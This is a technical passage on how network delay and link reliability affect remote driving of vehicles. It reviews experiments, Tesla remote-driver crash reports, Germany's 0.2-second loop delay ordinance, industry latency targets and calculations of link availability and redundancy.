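Some of the clearest recent curves of performance against delay come from tests without a human driver. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) used lane-keeping software as the remote driver. It steered a simulated car at a target speed of 30 km/h using only the delayed video and the car's speed. They tested six combinations of delay, with 30 runs each, on straights, right-angle turns and long bends. The delays below are the measured medians and include the system's own delay.

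| Video delay (ms) | Command delay (ms) | Runs completed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | about 9 | 30 |
| 136 | about 9 | 28 |
| 211 | about 9 | 15 |
| 287 | about 9 | 11 |
| 211 | 83 | 9 |
| 287 | 108 | 3 |

As the theory predicts, drivers corrected their steering based on an old view of the lane, so the car overshot, and the counter-correction overshot too. These failures appeared first in the curves.

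The fourth and fifth rows have almost the same total delay, 296 and 294 ms, but in the fifth row more of it is on the commands. The car completed 11 runs in one case and 9 in the other, a small difference for 30 runs. This fits the formula, in which only the sum matters, and supports specifying a limit for the whole loop rather than for the video alone.

Khalil and Kwon place the collapse between 150 and 225 ms of added one-way video delay. The system's own 62 ms delay brings the actual range to about 211 to 287 ms. Even this corrected range is not a limit for people, because software drove the car. The software kept the same settings at every delay and did not predict the car's movement, whereas a person would probably notice the weaving, slow down and steer more gently. However, a person's reaction time would add to the delay, and the tests involved no fatigue or traffic.

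The study also shows how an average can hide failures. For 95 per cent of the time in completed runs, the car's error stayed below 9.3 metres in the fourth row and below 4.6 metres in the fifth, even though fewer runs finished in the fifth. The average excluded the worst runs because they had ended in crashes. Any trial of remote driving that reports steering accuracy only for successful trips has the same problem.

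### People driving over a real network

*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (Ding and Eskandarian, 2026) describes an experiment closer to real remote driving, in which a person used a gaming steering wheel and pedals to drive a one-tenth-scale car over a 4G network while watching its camera feed. Commands took about 100 ms to reach the car, and information took about 300 ms to come back. The researchers also tested command delays of 300, 400 and 500 ms.

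One task was to change lanes and stop. The researchers then measured the gap between a wheel and the lane border and averaged it over three trials. The table gives the gap on the left in the laboratory. A negative figure means the wheel had crossed the border.

| Command delay | Direct steering at 0.65 m/s | Direct steering at 1.2 m/s | Assisted steering at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 33 cm | 29 cm | 30 cm |
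| 300 ms | 30 cm | 10 cm | 29 cm |
| 400 ms | 25 cm | −7 cm | 25 cm |
| 500 ms | 25 cm | −15 cm | 22 cm |

The longest delay made the driver's steering 8 cm less accurate at the lower speed and 44 cm less accurate at nearly twice that speed, enough to put a wheel over the line. The speed controller stayed on throughout these steering tests, so a driver who also had to manage speed might have done worse.

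These results are stronger evidence for the theory than for any particular limit. Ding and Eskandarian do not say how many people drove, and with only three trials per condition, chance could easily have affected the results. In car lengths per second, the model's speed of 1.2 m/s corresponds to 43 km/h in a full-sized car, but a small model has different tyres, weight and steering. Ding and Eskandarian also left the effect of lost packets for later work.

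Evidence from full-sized cars on public roads comes mainly from Vay, a company whose remote drivers bring hire cars to customers. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) studied 25 trainees who drove 14,292 km in total in Las Vegas, with a safety driver in the car. The roads had speed limits of up to 35 mph (56 km/h), and the study excluded darkness, rain and places with a poor connection. Safety drivers intervened 183 times because of something the remote driver did or failed to do, about once every 78 km.

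The rate of interventions fell with practice, most steeply in the first 400 km, and levelled off at around 400 to 500 km. Early on, common reasons for intervening were late braking for signs and late reactions to other road users or obstacles. Most interventions were for fairly minor matters. In 104 of them, the car had made, or would have made, other road users react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre, or it had committed a lesser traffic offence such as not stopping at a stop sign. Only two involved a significant chance of damage to the car.

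Hans and Adamy did not vary the delay, so the learning curve cannot show whether drivers got used to the delay or to the missing feel of the brakes, the flat picture or unfamiliar streets. In their questionnaire, 11 of 19 remote drivers named braking as a challenge and mentioned weak physical feedback and the difficulty of judging distance and speed. One experienced driver described releasing the accelerator a few metres before braking seemed necessary, which would compensate for either a delay or misjudged distance.

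The curve may also have arisen because trainees who did badly left before reaching 500 km, or because safety drivers became slower to intervene as they came to trust a colleague. Hans works for Vay, which supported the research. Even so, a decline this marked is probably due largely to real learning, and is a good reason not to judge experienced remote drivers by simulator studies of beginners.

The distance is too short to establish a crash rate. Even if there had been no crashes in those 14,292 km, the usual statistical rule would exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one crash every 4,800 km. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 800,000 km. The comparison is even harder because the safety driver prevents some crashes.

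### Constant and variable delay

With enough practice, a driver can learn a constant delay and steer or brake that much earlier. When the delay keeps changing, the same movement of the wheel seems to have different effects, and the driver cannot tell whether the van is responding slowly or needs more steering.

In the simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues, variable delay did not consistently make driving worse than constant delay did. This may be because many frames arrive sooner than the most delayed ones, so a variable delay can be shorter on average than the constant delay it replaces. The results may also depend on how fast the delay changes. Small differences in delay between frames mostly look like uneven motion, whereas a rise from 100 to 400 ms during a turn changes how the vehicle handles.

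Newer studies do not show whether a varying delay affects operators differently from a constant delay of the same average length. Khalil and Kwon deliberately used constant delays. Ding and Eskandarian used a real network whose delay varied, but did not make this comparison.

Designers must choose how long to buffer the video. On the cellular networks in central Copenhagen, a buffer that waited for all but the slowest 1 per cent of packets from the vehicle would hold everything back until about 130 ms had passed. The delay would be nearly constant, but a typical packet would be held for about 110 ms, which adds a constant 13 degrees of phase lag at 2 rad/s. A shorter buffer seems better for remote driving, provided that the screen shows the driver when the picture is late. The longer buffer would do no harm for a remote assistant looking at a stationary van.

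### Driving more slowly

Speed is the easiest remedy to apply. At low speed, a steering error moves the vehicle sideways much more slowly, so the driver has longer to notice it. For small angles, and ignoring tyre slip, the sideways movement during a delay is

y = ½ × (v² × δ ÷ L) × τ²,

where v is the speed, δ the unwanted steering angle in radians, L the distance between the axles and τ the delay. If the van's axles are 3 metres apart and its wheels are 2 degrees off for half a second, it moves 28 cm sideways at 50 km/h but only 7 cm at 25 km/h. Halving the speed reduces the movement to a quarter, as does halving the delay. A company that cannot improve its link can therefore often buy the same steering margin by driving more slowly.

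The lane-change results from the model car support the same conclusion. The Las Vegas data are more ambiguous. Hans and Adamy examined 558 episodes of hard braking from a separate set of drives by 20 remote drivers. When a driver braked late for a stop sign or red light, the initial speed was above 12 mph (19 km/h) in 89 per cent of cases. Hans and Adamy's view that speed is crucial in these manoeuvres is plausible, but the figure alone does not show it, because drivers on such streets would normally approach most junctions faster than 19 km/h, however well they brake.

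Driving slowly also has drawbacks that a steering formula leaves out. A van doing 15 km/h on a 50 km/h road encourages other drivers to overtake dangerously. Slow remote driving is best suited to car parks, dead ends and short moves out of the way, and is a poor way to handle a delay that affects an entire journey.

### Predictive displays

A predictive display shows the driver where the vehicle probably is now, instead of where it was when the camera took the picture. The remote station can calculate the effect of the commands it has sent before that effect appears in the video. It can then draw the vehicle's predicted position or path over the old picture, or shift the picture to match the predicted viewpoint.

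Predictive displays are well established in robotics. In *The Phantom Robot*, Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990) laid a computer-drawn robot arm over delayed video of the real one. The drawn arm responded to the operator at once and the real arm followed later, so the operator could keep moving the arm without waiting after every step.

Prediction works best for the machine under control and a scene that stays still. Suppose the van drives at 50 km/h and the whole loop takes half a second. The station can predict the van's 7 metres of travel quite accurately from its speed and steering. A cyclist at 18 km/h covers 2.5 metres in the same time, but may brake or turn. No calculation can show a child who stepped into the road after the camera took the picture. A shifted picture may be dangerous if it looks so convincing that the driver forgets how old it is. Drawing the prediction as a plain outline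 over the real video seems safer, because the driver can still tell what was predicted from what the camera recorded.

Vay's remote station has some similar aids. Its screens show the car's planned path, a one-metre margin on each side, and the system's latency. Experienced drivers told Hans and Adamy that they used a stopping-distance display to stop at the right place. This suggests that drivers find such aids useful, but the study did not compare driving with and without them. A path drawn on the screen compensates for delay only if its calculation includes the delay.

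### Sending goals

A more thorough remedy is to remove the person from the fast part of the control loop. Ferrell and Sheridan developed this idea in *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967). In supervisory control, the person sends a goal and a computer beside the machine carries it out, using local sensors whose readings reach the controls without crossing a long link.

In the assisted car that Ding and Eskandarian built, the person still turns a steering wheel, but a computer in the car converts the commands into a path and speed to follow. The computer corrects departures from that path and speed every 20 ms and learns to compensate for slopes, wind and similar disturbances. This assistance kept the car's wheels inside the lane and, outdoors at 2 m/s with a command delay of 500 ms, reduced the largest speed error from 1.3 to 0.6 m/s.

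They also prove that the car's tracking errors stay within a fixed bound, however long the delay is. The proof relies on a method called wave variables, in which each end transmits a particular mixture of commands and measurements so that a delay cannot add energy to the loop. The bound covers only how closely the car follows the commands it receives, not whether those commands are good. The proof also assumes that the driver adds no energy to the loop, and a driver who overcorrects in response to a delayed picture may well break that assumption. Delay had only a small effect in their computer simulations, but these used a simple automatic controller in place of the driver, so they do not show how delay affects people.

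Waymo's remote assistants are not part of the fast control loop, so delay does not directly affect the car's stability. But some stuck vehicles cannot carry out a new goal and need someone to drive them remotely, often in a cramped or unusual place. The reported crashes under remote driving have happened in these situations.

### Crashes under remote driving

Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Tesla withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes until May 2026, when it released 17 of them. Two described crashes that happened while a remote driver was in control, and a later filing described a third.

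| Date and place | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The remote driver turned left from the side of the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph (13 km/h) |
| January 2026, Austin | The remote driver took over a stopped car, drove straight on and hit a construction barricade | 9 mph (14 km/h) |
| May 2026, Houston | The remote driver was recovering a car from a dead end, entered a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph (3 km/h) |

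*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) describes the two Austin crashes, and Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the Houston one. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that both Austin cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers. Having an employee in the car was therefore not enough to prevent either collision.

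By late November 2026, the total number of crashes involving a remote driver had reached five, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter sharply critical of Tesla. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the remote driver took over. In two of the reports, the remote operator was missing from the driver-type field and mentioned only in the written description. All five reports listed the automated system as engaged. Anyone who counted these crashes from the data fields alone would therefore miss some of them and might blame the software for the rest.

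None of the descriptions quoted for the first three crashes mentions delay. It could have contributed in Austin, where a car at 8 or 9 mph would travel about 2 metres in half a second, enough to matter when turning beside a kerb or passing a barricade. It is a much less likely cause in Houston, where the car would have moved 45 cm in that time and the driver apparently could not see the stump. SelfDrivingCars360's *Tesla robotaxis tied to two collisions* reports that Tesla had told regulators it allows remote driving only below 10 mph (16 km/h), and all three speeds are within that limit. Low speed probably kept the damage small, but drivers still cannot see obstacles that the cameras miss.

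Crash reports cover only collisions, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision does not show how risky remote driving is. Tesla does not publish how often or how far its staff drive remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. A rough comparison suggests that remote drivers crash more often per kilometre than the software does. Motorhead counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025, and remote drivers were in control in five of them, or 12 per cent. Their short, slow moves almost certainly account for far less than 12 per cent of the distance. However, remote drivers take over in dead ends and construction zones where the software could not continue, so the comparison is not a fair test of either.

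Comparisons between companies need the same caution. By Motorhead's count, none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a crash with a remote driver in control. Waymo says that it does not use remote driving, so its reports are very unlikely to include one. Its trained staff do have a tool that can move a stuck car forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, but Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training. The companies also write these reports themselves, and Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a page that republishes one of them, warns that involvement in a crash does not establish fault. To find out whether delay played a part, investigators would need the vehicle's record of the loop delay and the age of the image the remote driver saw in the seconds before impact.

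## Setting a limit on delay

The simplest way to limit delay is to decide how far a vehicle may travel before the remote driver can affect it. At a steady speed, that distance is

d = v × τ,

where v is the speed and τ the loop delay. The longest acceptable delay is therefore

τ = d ÷ v.

At 50 km/h the example van covers 13.9 metres a second. If 2 metres of travel without control is tolerable, the loop delay can be at most 0.14 seconds at that speed and 0.72 seconds at 10 km/h.

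Choosing the distance is harder. One method starts with the length of clear road that the driver can see and subtracts the distance needed for reacting and braking. Suppose a remote driver can see 32 metres ahead on a street lined with parked cars, and the van is travelling at 50 km/h. According to 5GAA (2021), an association of carmakers and telecoms companies, reaction time is usually assumed to be about one second, during which the van travels 13.9 metres. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a firm stop on a dry road, takes another 13.8 metres. That leaves 4.3 metres, which the van covers in 0.31 seconds, so the loop delay can be no longer than that.

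If rain reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared, reacting and braking take 38 metres, and no link is fast enough. At 40 km/h on the same wet road, they take 26.5 metres, which leaves room for a delay of 0.49 seconds. A limit on delay therefore means little unless it specifies the speed and road surface.

### Germany's remote driving ordinance

Germany has written a numerical limit on delay into law. Its remote driving ordinance, the StVFernLV, took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. The federal law gazette published it as *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), only individual EU member states such as Germany have regulated remote driving so far.

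The ordinance covers cars, buses, vans and lorries that a person outside the vehicle drives on public roads. The armed forces, police, fire service and some other public bodies are exempt where their duties require it. The remote driver is legally the driver, and both the driver and the remote station must be in Germany. The country's separate law on autonomous driving still applies. The delay limit would apply if a remote driver took over the example van in Berlin, but not if a remote assistant only approved a manoeuvre that the van then carried out itself.

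### What the 0.2 seconds include

Under Annex 1, the loop delay (glass-to-glass latency plus command latency) may not exceed 0.2 seconds unless the company takes extra measures. Because the limit applies to the sum, a company with slow cameras can compensate with a fast command path. 5GAA had already argued in 2021 that separate limits for each direction were unnecessary, since the total delay is what affects remote driving.

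Counting the delay around the whole loop removes most of the ambiguity in California's disclosure rule. An applicant with the Luxembourg research car would have to report about 230 ms, not just the network's 25 ms, and the car would exceed the limit by about 30 ms. A geostationary link, with a minimum delay of 480 ms, would exceed it by much more.

The limit excludes any delay after the command reaches the actuator. In the Luxembourg car, the steering controller and mechanics appeared to take another 270 ms. At 50 km/h the van would travel 3.8 metres in that time, more than the limit allows for the rest of the delay. A driver on board also waits for the car to respond, but a motor that turns the steering on command can add delay that a direct mechanical connection does not. Measuring up to the first movement of the wheels would include this delay.

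Sound from around the vehicle must reach the driver no later than the picture, so if the video is 400 ms late, the sound may be too. Signals that directly help with driving, such as a brake fault alert or a warning from an assistance system, have a separate limit of 200 ms.

The remote station must also display the vehicle's lane and path, the current loop delay, and the stopping distance, including the distance travelled during that delay. Instead of showing the delay as a number, the company can draw an estimated position or path over the video, which comes close to requiring a simple predictive display.

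### When the delay passes the limit

A delay above 0.2 seconds does not end the journey. The station must warn the driver with a visible, audible or tactile signal, then calculate and display a lower maximum speed. The driver has to slow to that speed as safely as the traffic allows. The calculation is

new speed = old speed × 0.2 ÷ τ.

At 50 km/h, the van travels 2.78 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the new maximum is

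50 × 0.2 ÷ 0.25 = 40 km/h,

at which the van again travels 2.78 metres during the delay.

The next step is stranger. If the delay is still above 0.2 seconds when the van reaches 40 km/h, the ordinance requires a new calculation that starts from 40 km/h. The result is 32 km/h, and the one after that is 25.6 km/h. After n calculations at a constant delay, the maximum is

vₙ = v₀ × (0.2 ÷ τ)ⁿ,

where v₀ is the speed at which the delay first passed the limit. After ten calculations the van would be down to 5.4 km/h.

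The ordinance sets no minimum speed or interval between calculations. A driver braking gently, at 1 metre per second squared, would slow from 50 to 25.6 km/h in less than seven seconds. A persistent delay of 0.21 seconds reduces the van's speed in smaller steps than a delay of 0.4 seconds, but both eventually bring it almost to a standstill. Taken literally, the rule allows the delay to exceed 0.2 seconds briefly, but not during sustained driving.

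The ministry may not have intended this. The worked examples in the ordinance stop after the first step, which is evidently meant to keep the uncontrolled distance constant. Repeating the calculation shrinks that distance to 2.22 metres at 32 km/h and 1.78 metres at 25.6 km/h. If the calculation always started from the original speed, the van could continue at 40 km/h as long as the delay stayed at 0.25 seconds. Until the licensing authority settles the point, a company would be wise to design for the literal wording.

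Remote-driven vehicles may never exceed 80 km/h, however fast the link. At that speed they travel 4.44 metres in 0.2 seconds.

### The whole stopping distance

The distance travelled during the loop delay is only a small part of the distance needed to stop. The table uses the same assumptions as before: a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 metres per second squared. Totals may differ slightly because of rounding.

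| Speed and loop delay | During the delay (m) | Reaction (m) | Braking (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h, 0.2 s | 4.4 | 22.2 | 35.3 | 61.9 |
| 50 km/h, 0.2 s | 2.8 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 30.4 |
| 50 km/h, 0.25 s | 3.5 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 31.1 |
| 40 km/h, 0.25 s | 2.8 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 22.7 |
| 32 km/h, 0.25 s | 2.2 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 16.8 |
| 25.6 km/h, 0.25 s | 1.8 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 12.5 |

At 50 km/h, the extra 0.05 seconds of delay adds 0.7 metres to the total stopping distance. The van could cancel this out by slowing to about 49 km/h, while slowing to 40 km/h shortens the distance by more than 8 metres. The ordinance is therefore much stricter than braking alone would justify. The effect of delay on steering is the better argument for it.

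The road surface affects braking distance more than the delay affects reaction distance. On the wet road, braking from 50 km/h takes 24.1 metres instead of 13.8, a difference nearly four times the distance travelled in 0.2 seconds. In VDA's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf der Verordnung*, a response to the draft of May 2024, Germany's carmakers pointed out that a vehicle can only estimate the grip of the road. The braking distance also depends on how hard the driver brakes. The final text therefore calls for estimated reaction and braking distances.

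The carmakers suggested displaying where the vehicle would come to rest if it began an automatic stop, because the braking pressure is known in that case. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, proposed the same. Such a display would probably be more accurate, but it would leave out the remote driver's reaction time, and a driver could easily mistake it for the distance needed to stop manually. The ministry was right not to adopt it as a replacement.

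### Why published targets differ

Published delay targets for remote driving range from less than 10 ms to several hundred, mostly because they count different parts of the delay. Next G Alliance, a North American group that promotes 6G networks, gives the strictest target in its list of requirements, *Autonomous Vehicles (fully cooperative and automated vehicle) Teleoperated driving*. That target covers only the time a packet takes to travel through the network. 5GAA collected several other targets, including those of the European research projects 5GCroCo and 5G-MOBIX, along with measurements from RoboAuto, which makes remote control systems.

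| Source | Delay (ms) | What it covers | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next G Alliance | Under 10 each way | One packet's trip through the network | 120–350 |
| 5GCroCo, network | 40 | Software in the vehicle to software at the station | Below 15 |
| 5GAA | 100 + 20 | Vehicle to operator, plus operator to vehicle | Up to 50 |
| 5GCroCo, picture | 150 | Event in front of the camera to its display | Below 15 |
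| RoboAuto, measured | 145 + 20 | Glass-to-glass latency, plus command latency | Above 50 |
| 5G-MOBIX | 120 + 80 | Camera to display, plus controls to vehicle | Up to 8 |
| Germany | 200 in total | Glass-to-glass latency, plus command latency | Up to 80 |
| 5GCroCo, path instructions | 300 | Event to display, for a vehicle that follows a path by itself | Below 15 |

The two 5GCroCo figures for remote driving describe the same system. The network may take 40 ms of the 150 ms that pass before the operator sees an event, and the camera, computers and screen can use the rest. 5G-MOBIX, which planned to control an automated tourist bus remotely, calculated a total delay of 197 ms, including 65 ms for the network, 33 ms for encoding the video and 40 ms for the controls at the remote station. The total also includes 20 ms for a "human factor", but this figure comes from research on how quickly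 people perceive flicker and is far too short for a driver's reaction.

The 10 ms target therefore does not conflict with Germany's 200 ms. A network that just met the 10 ms target would take 20 ms for both directions, compared with 25 ms in the Luxembourg tests. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 7 centimetres in the 5 ms saved.

The targets also differ on how the delay limit should vary with speed. 5GAA sets the same 120 ms for remote driving at 50 km/h and for remote steering at no more than 10 km/h. 5G-MOBIX and Germany both arrive at 200 ms, but in that time a vehicle covers 0.44 metres at 8 km/h and 4.4 metres at 80 km/h. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that 200 ms is the right limit.

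5G-MOBIX linked delay to speed in its operating rule, which required the bus to slow below 8 km/h or stop whenever total delay exceeded 200 ms. Its drivers took a bend correctly at 5 km/h with 50 ms of added delay but ran wide at 15 km/h with 150 ms. This fits the idea of limiting how far a vehicle travels during the delay, although speed and delay changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

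### Averages and peaks

A target expressed as an average can hide the most dangerous moments. Suppose the van's loop delay is 160 ms for most of an hour's drive, but rises to a full second for 36 seconds in total, or 1 per cent of the time. The average is

0.99 × 160 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 168 ms,

comfortably below 200 ms. During those 36 seconds, however, the van travels almost 14 metres before any command based on what the driver sees can take effect. If the 36 seconds fall at junctions, where the driver has most to react to, the average is even more misleading.

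The same problem can arise within a single video frame, because the screen cannot show the full frame until its last packet arrives. At 30 frames a second, a video stream as large as the Copenhagen test stream would need about 17 packets per frame. In the city centre, the slowest 1 per cent of packets from the vehicle took more than 130 ms. If these were scattered at random, about 16 per cent of frames would contain at least one. But slow packets tend to come in groups, which affects fewer frames but makes each period of delay longer.

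The ordinance applies its limit to the current loop delay and sets no averaging period or minimum duration for an excess, so even a brief peak triggers the warning and the lower speed. The measuring method still matters. If a station averaged its readings over a minute, a single second with a delay of 1,000 ms would raise the figure from 160 to only 174 ms, and the driver would get no warning.

However, a link whose delay hovers around the 0.2-second limit would produce constant warnings, which drivers might learn to ignore. A company therefore needs a typical delay well below the limit. RoboAuto's 165 ms leaves a margin of 35 ms, which is too small for variation like that in Copenhagen, where the slowest packets took over 100 ms longer than the typical packet.

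### What industry asked for

The carmakers regarded the limit as unachievable in real operation, since they expected peaks above 0.2 seconds even under ideal technical conditions. RoboAuto's equipment reached 165 ms over a 4G network by 2021, which suggests that they overstated the problem, since a typical delay below the limit is clearly possible. Their objection about peaks is much stronger. VDA proposed that a vehicle should begin an automatic stop only after the delay had exceeded the limit for a certain time, but did not suggest how long.

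VDA and Bitkom complained that nobody had explained why 0.2 seconds was safe and a slightly longer delay was not. They wanted the limit to vary with speed, because a slower vehicle covers less distance during the same delay. Bitkom wanted to replace the fixed limits with ones suited to each system's equipment and the top speed in its area, which the authorities would check before approval.

| Objection to the draft | Final text |
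|---|---|
| The limit has no derivation and should vary with speed | Keeps 0.2 seconds at every speed and gives no derivation |
| Peaks will exceed 0.2 seconds | Allows an excess with extra measures, but sets no tolerated duration |
| A permanent delay display distracts drivers | Keeps the display, but allows a graphic instead of a number |
| Braking distance is only an estimate | Asks for an estimate |
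| It is unclear who has control during the delay | Makes the remote driver the legal driver |
| Small delivery robots should be included | Leaves them out |

The second change also removed a contradiction. The draft forbade any delay above 0.2 seconds but included a table of reduced speeds for a delay of 0.25 seconds. The final text makes clear that the table applies when the delay exceeds the normal limit.

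The question of control arose because the draft defined the "travel delay" as the distance a vehicle covers "without control". Bitkom feared that this would make liability for accidents and traffic offences unclear. By November 2024, the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), a later draft, had changed the wording to "without control by the remote-controlling person". That draft and the final ordinance also treat the remote driver as the driver while they control, or are required to control, the vehicle. The remote driver therefore seems to keep a driver's legal duties for those 2.78 metres, even though nothing they do over that distance can affect the van. This is harsh on the driver, but otherwise the vehicle would legally have no driver several times a minute.

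The associations were largely right about speed. The ordinance allows a vehicle to travel 4.44 metres without control at 80 km/h. If the van leaves a blocked street at 5 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, it travels only 35 centimetres without control, yet the driver has to slow to 4 km/h and then slower still. The steering formula also supports a limit based on distance. For a given steering error, the sideways drift during the delay depends only on the distance travelled without control, which is speed multiplied by delay.

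But a limit on distance alone would be too lenient at low speeds. If 4.44 metres were acceptable at every speed, the van could have a delay of 0.32 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.6 seconds at 10 km/h. A pedestrian walks more than 2 metres in 1.6 seconds, however slowly the van is moving. Limiting both distance and time would meet the associations' objection without allowing such long delays.

Bitkom's alternative, a separate limit for each system, would suit the technology better, but it would require the authorities to judge each company's safety case before they have much experience of remote driving. A fixed number is easier to enforce during a trial, even if it is partly arbitrary.

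Bitkom's case against the delay display is more persuasive. Bitkom reported that test drivers did not always take the displayed delay into account and argued that extra information on the screen could overload them. Allowing companies to draw the delay as a position or path is a sensible compromise, because the driver can use it without doing arithmetic.

The ministry also dropped a requirement for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle in front. Remotely driven vehicles must still have automatic emergency braking, and those on motorways must have lane-keeping assistance. These systems use sensors on the vehicle, so they react without waiting for the link. They reduce some of the danger from delay but do not count towards the 0.2 seconds.

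### Approvals and first results

A company needs two approvals to operate under the ordinance. The Federal Motor Transport Authority licenses the vehicle together with its remote control equipment, and a state authority approves the area where it will drive. The area application must include a map of network coverage and available bandwidth. The state authority must also check places where the signal may be poor, such as tunnels and streets between tall buildings. VDA had objected that licensing each vehicle individually would prevent large fleets. The final text keeps individual licences but allows one application to cover any number of identical vehicles.

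There appear to be no public reports of a vehicle licensed under the ordinance by early December 2026. *Germany*, an early 2026 review by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the procedure but names no approved vehicle. One likely reason is that companies can still use individual exemption permits, which Vay says remote driving in Germany previously depended on. The ordinance allows this until 31 December 2026. Vay's *A huge step for us and for the future of teledriving* reports that Hamburg allowed the company to make test drives without a safety driver under such a permit. This required a positive assessment by the inspection company TÜV SÜD, but the permit does not indicate whether a system can meet the new limit.

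The ordinance's legal basis is also disputed. It relies on a clause that permits temporary exceptions to traffic law for experiments, provided the rules prevent danger to road safety. Bird & Bird question whether remote driving meets this condition, given its transmission delays, and note that Germany's transport ministers called the clause unsuitable in October 2024. A successful legal challenge could end the trial early.

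If companies do use the ordinance, it should produce better evidence on delay than the American crash reports. Vehicles must record their latency and available bandwidth throughout every remote drive. After a crash, a near miss or a departure from the lane caused by delay, the company must immediately send the authority the data from ten seconds before the event to ten seconds after. These records could show whether crashes and near misses become more common when the delay exceeds 0.2 seconds, and whether this depends on speed.

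Each vehicle's keeper must also commission independent research into road safety, the effects on remote drivers and the suitability of the ordinance's requirements. The researchers report every year, and their final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration. For any vehicle registered after November 2027, that deadline falls after the ordinance expires.

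## Setting reliability and detecting a lost link

Germany's limit on delay applies to a link that is slow but still working. Links also fail, so a company that depends on one has to decide how often it can accept a failure, and how long the vehicle and the remote station should wait before treating the link as lost.

### Availability, continuity and integrity

The simplest model treats a link as either on or off. Pang, Kendall and Clarke (2025), in *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties*, assume that the on and off periods have exponentially distributed lengths, so that short periods are common and long ones increasingly rare. Availability is then the share of time the link is on:

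A = U ÷ (U + D),

where U is the average length of an on period and D that of an off period. Continuity is the chance that a link that is on at the start of a task stays on until the end:

C = e^(−t ÷ U),

where t is the length of the task. Integrity is the chance that a message does not contain an undetected error. In its simplest form,

I = 1 − p × k,

where p is the share of messages that the link corrupts and k the share of corrupted messages that pass the receiver's check.

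Two links with 99 per cent availability can behave very differently. Suppose one works for 198 seconds on average and then breaks for 2. A remote assistant who needs 30 seconds of video has an 86 per cent chance of seeing it without a break. If the other link works for 1,980 seconds on average and then breaks for 20, the chance rises to 98.5 per cent, but its breaks are ten times as long on average. An availability requirement therefore needs a separate limit on the length of breaks.

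Pang and colleagues combine availability, continuity and delay in a single measure called communicability. Its formula sets the number of interruptions per second equal to the share of time the link is off. This implies breaks of about one second for any link with 99 per cent availability, so the measure cannot distinguish between two such links whose breaks differ in length.

Integrity depends mostly on the receiver's check. Suppose the link randomly corrupts one in a thousand of the van's hundred commands a second. A 16-bit check misses about one corrupted message in 65,536, so it would let through a false command about every 182 hours. A 32-bit check would let one through about every 12 million hours. When the check catches an error, the van discards the command and waits for the next, which reduces continuity slightly but doesn't affect integrity. These figures apply only to random errors,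 and protection against deliberate tampering needs cryptography.

The aviation industry defines continuity differently. uAvionix's *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in Challenging Terrain Leveraging Path and Link Diversity* (2024) quotes DO-377A, a US standard for aircraft C2 links, which defines continuity as the chance that a transaction, such as a command and its acknowledgement, finishes before an expiry time, provided the link was available when the transaction began. A short break in the link does not reduce continuity if the transaction can still finish in time.

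A continuity figure means little without its expiry time, which can change the figure greatly. For an exchange that needs one second of working link, on the link that breaks for 2 seconds at a time, continuity is 99.5 per cent if any break counts as a failure. If the system can try again for up to 15 seconds, the expiry time that uAvionix used, continuity is above 99.999 per cent. Fifteen seconds may be acceptable for sending an aircraft a new waypoint, but the van would travel 208 metres in that time.

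### When two links fail together

The van has two cellular networks, and it loses contact only when both are down. If each has an availability of 99 per cent and they fail independently, both are down for

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of the time, which gives a combined availability of 99.99 per cent.

Independence is a generous assumption. The two networks may share a mast, a power supply or a fibre cable, and a tunnel blocks both. If a tenth of each link's outages have a cause that also takes down the other, both are down for

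0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

of the time, and combined availability is only about 99.9 per cent.

| Arrangement | Availability | Time without any link, per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One link | 99% | 10 hours |
| Two links, independent | 99.99% | 6 minutes |
| Two links, a tenth of outages shared | 99.89% | 65 minutes |
| Three links, a tenth of outages shared by all | 99.90% | 60 minutes |

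A third link with the same weakness saves only five minutes. The money would be better spent on removing a shared cause of failure, for instance by replacing one of the cellular networks with a satellite link. Shared equipment also limits availability. If both of the van's networks reach the remote station through one router that works 99.9 per cent of the time, the combined availability falls from 99.99 to 99.89 per cent, and better networks could not raise it above 99.9 per cent.

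The uAvionix trial gives some idea of how independent different kinds of link are in practice. The company, which makes C2 equipment, tested a dedicated aviation radio, a cellular link and Starlink for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. A crewed Cessna carrying the equipment of a remotely piloted aircraft made 15 flights over a Montana lake on one day in October 2024.

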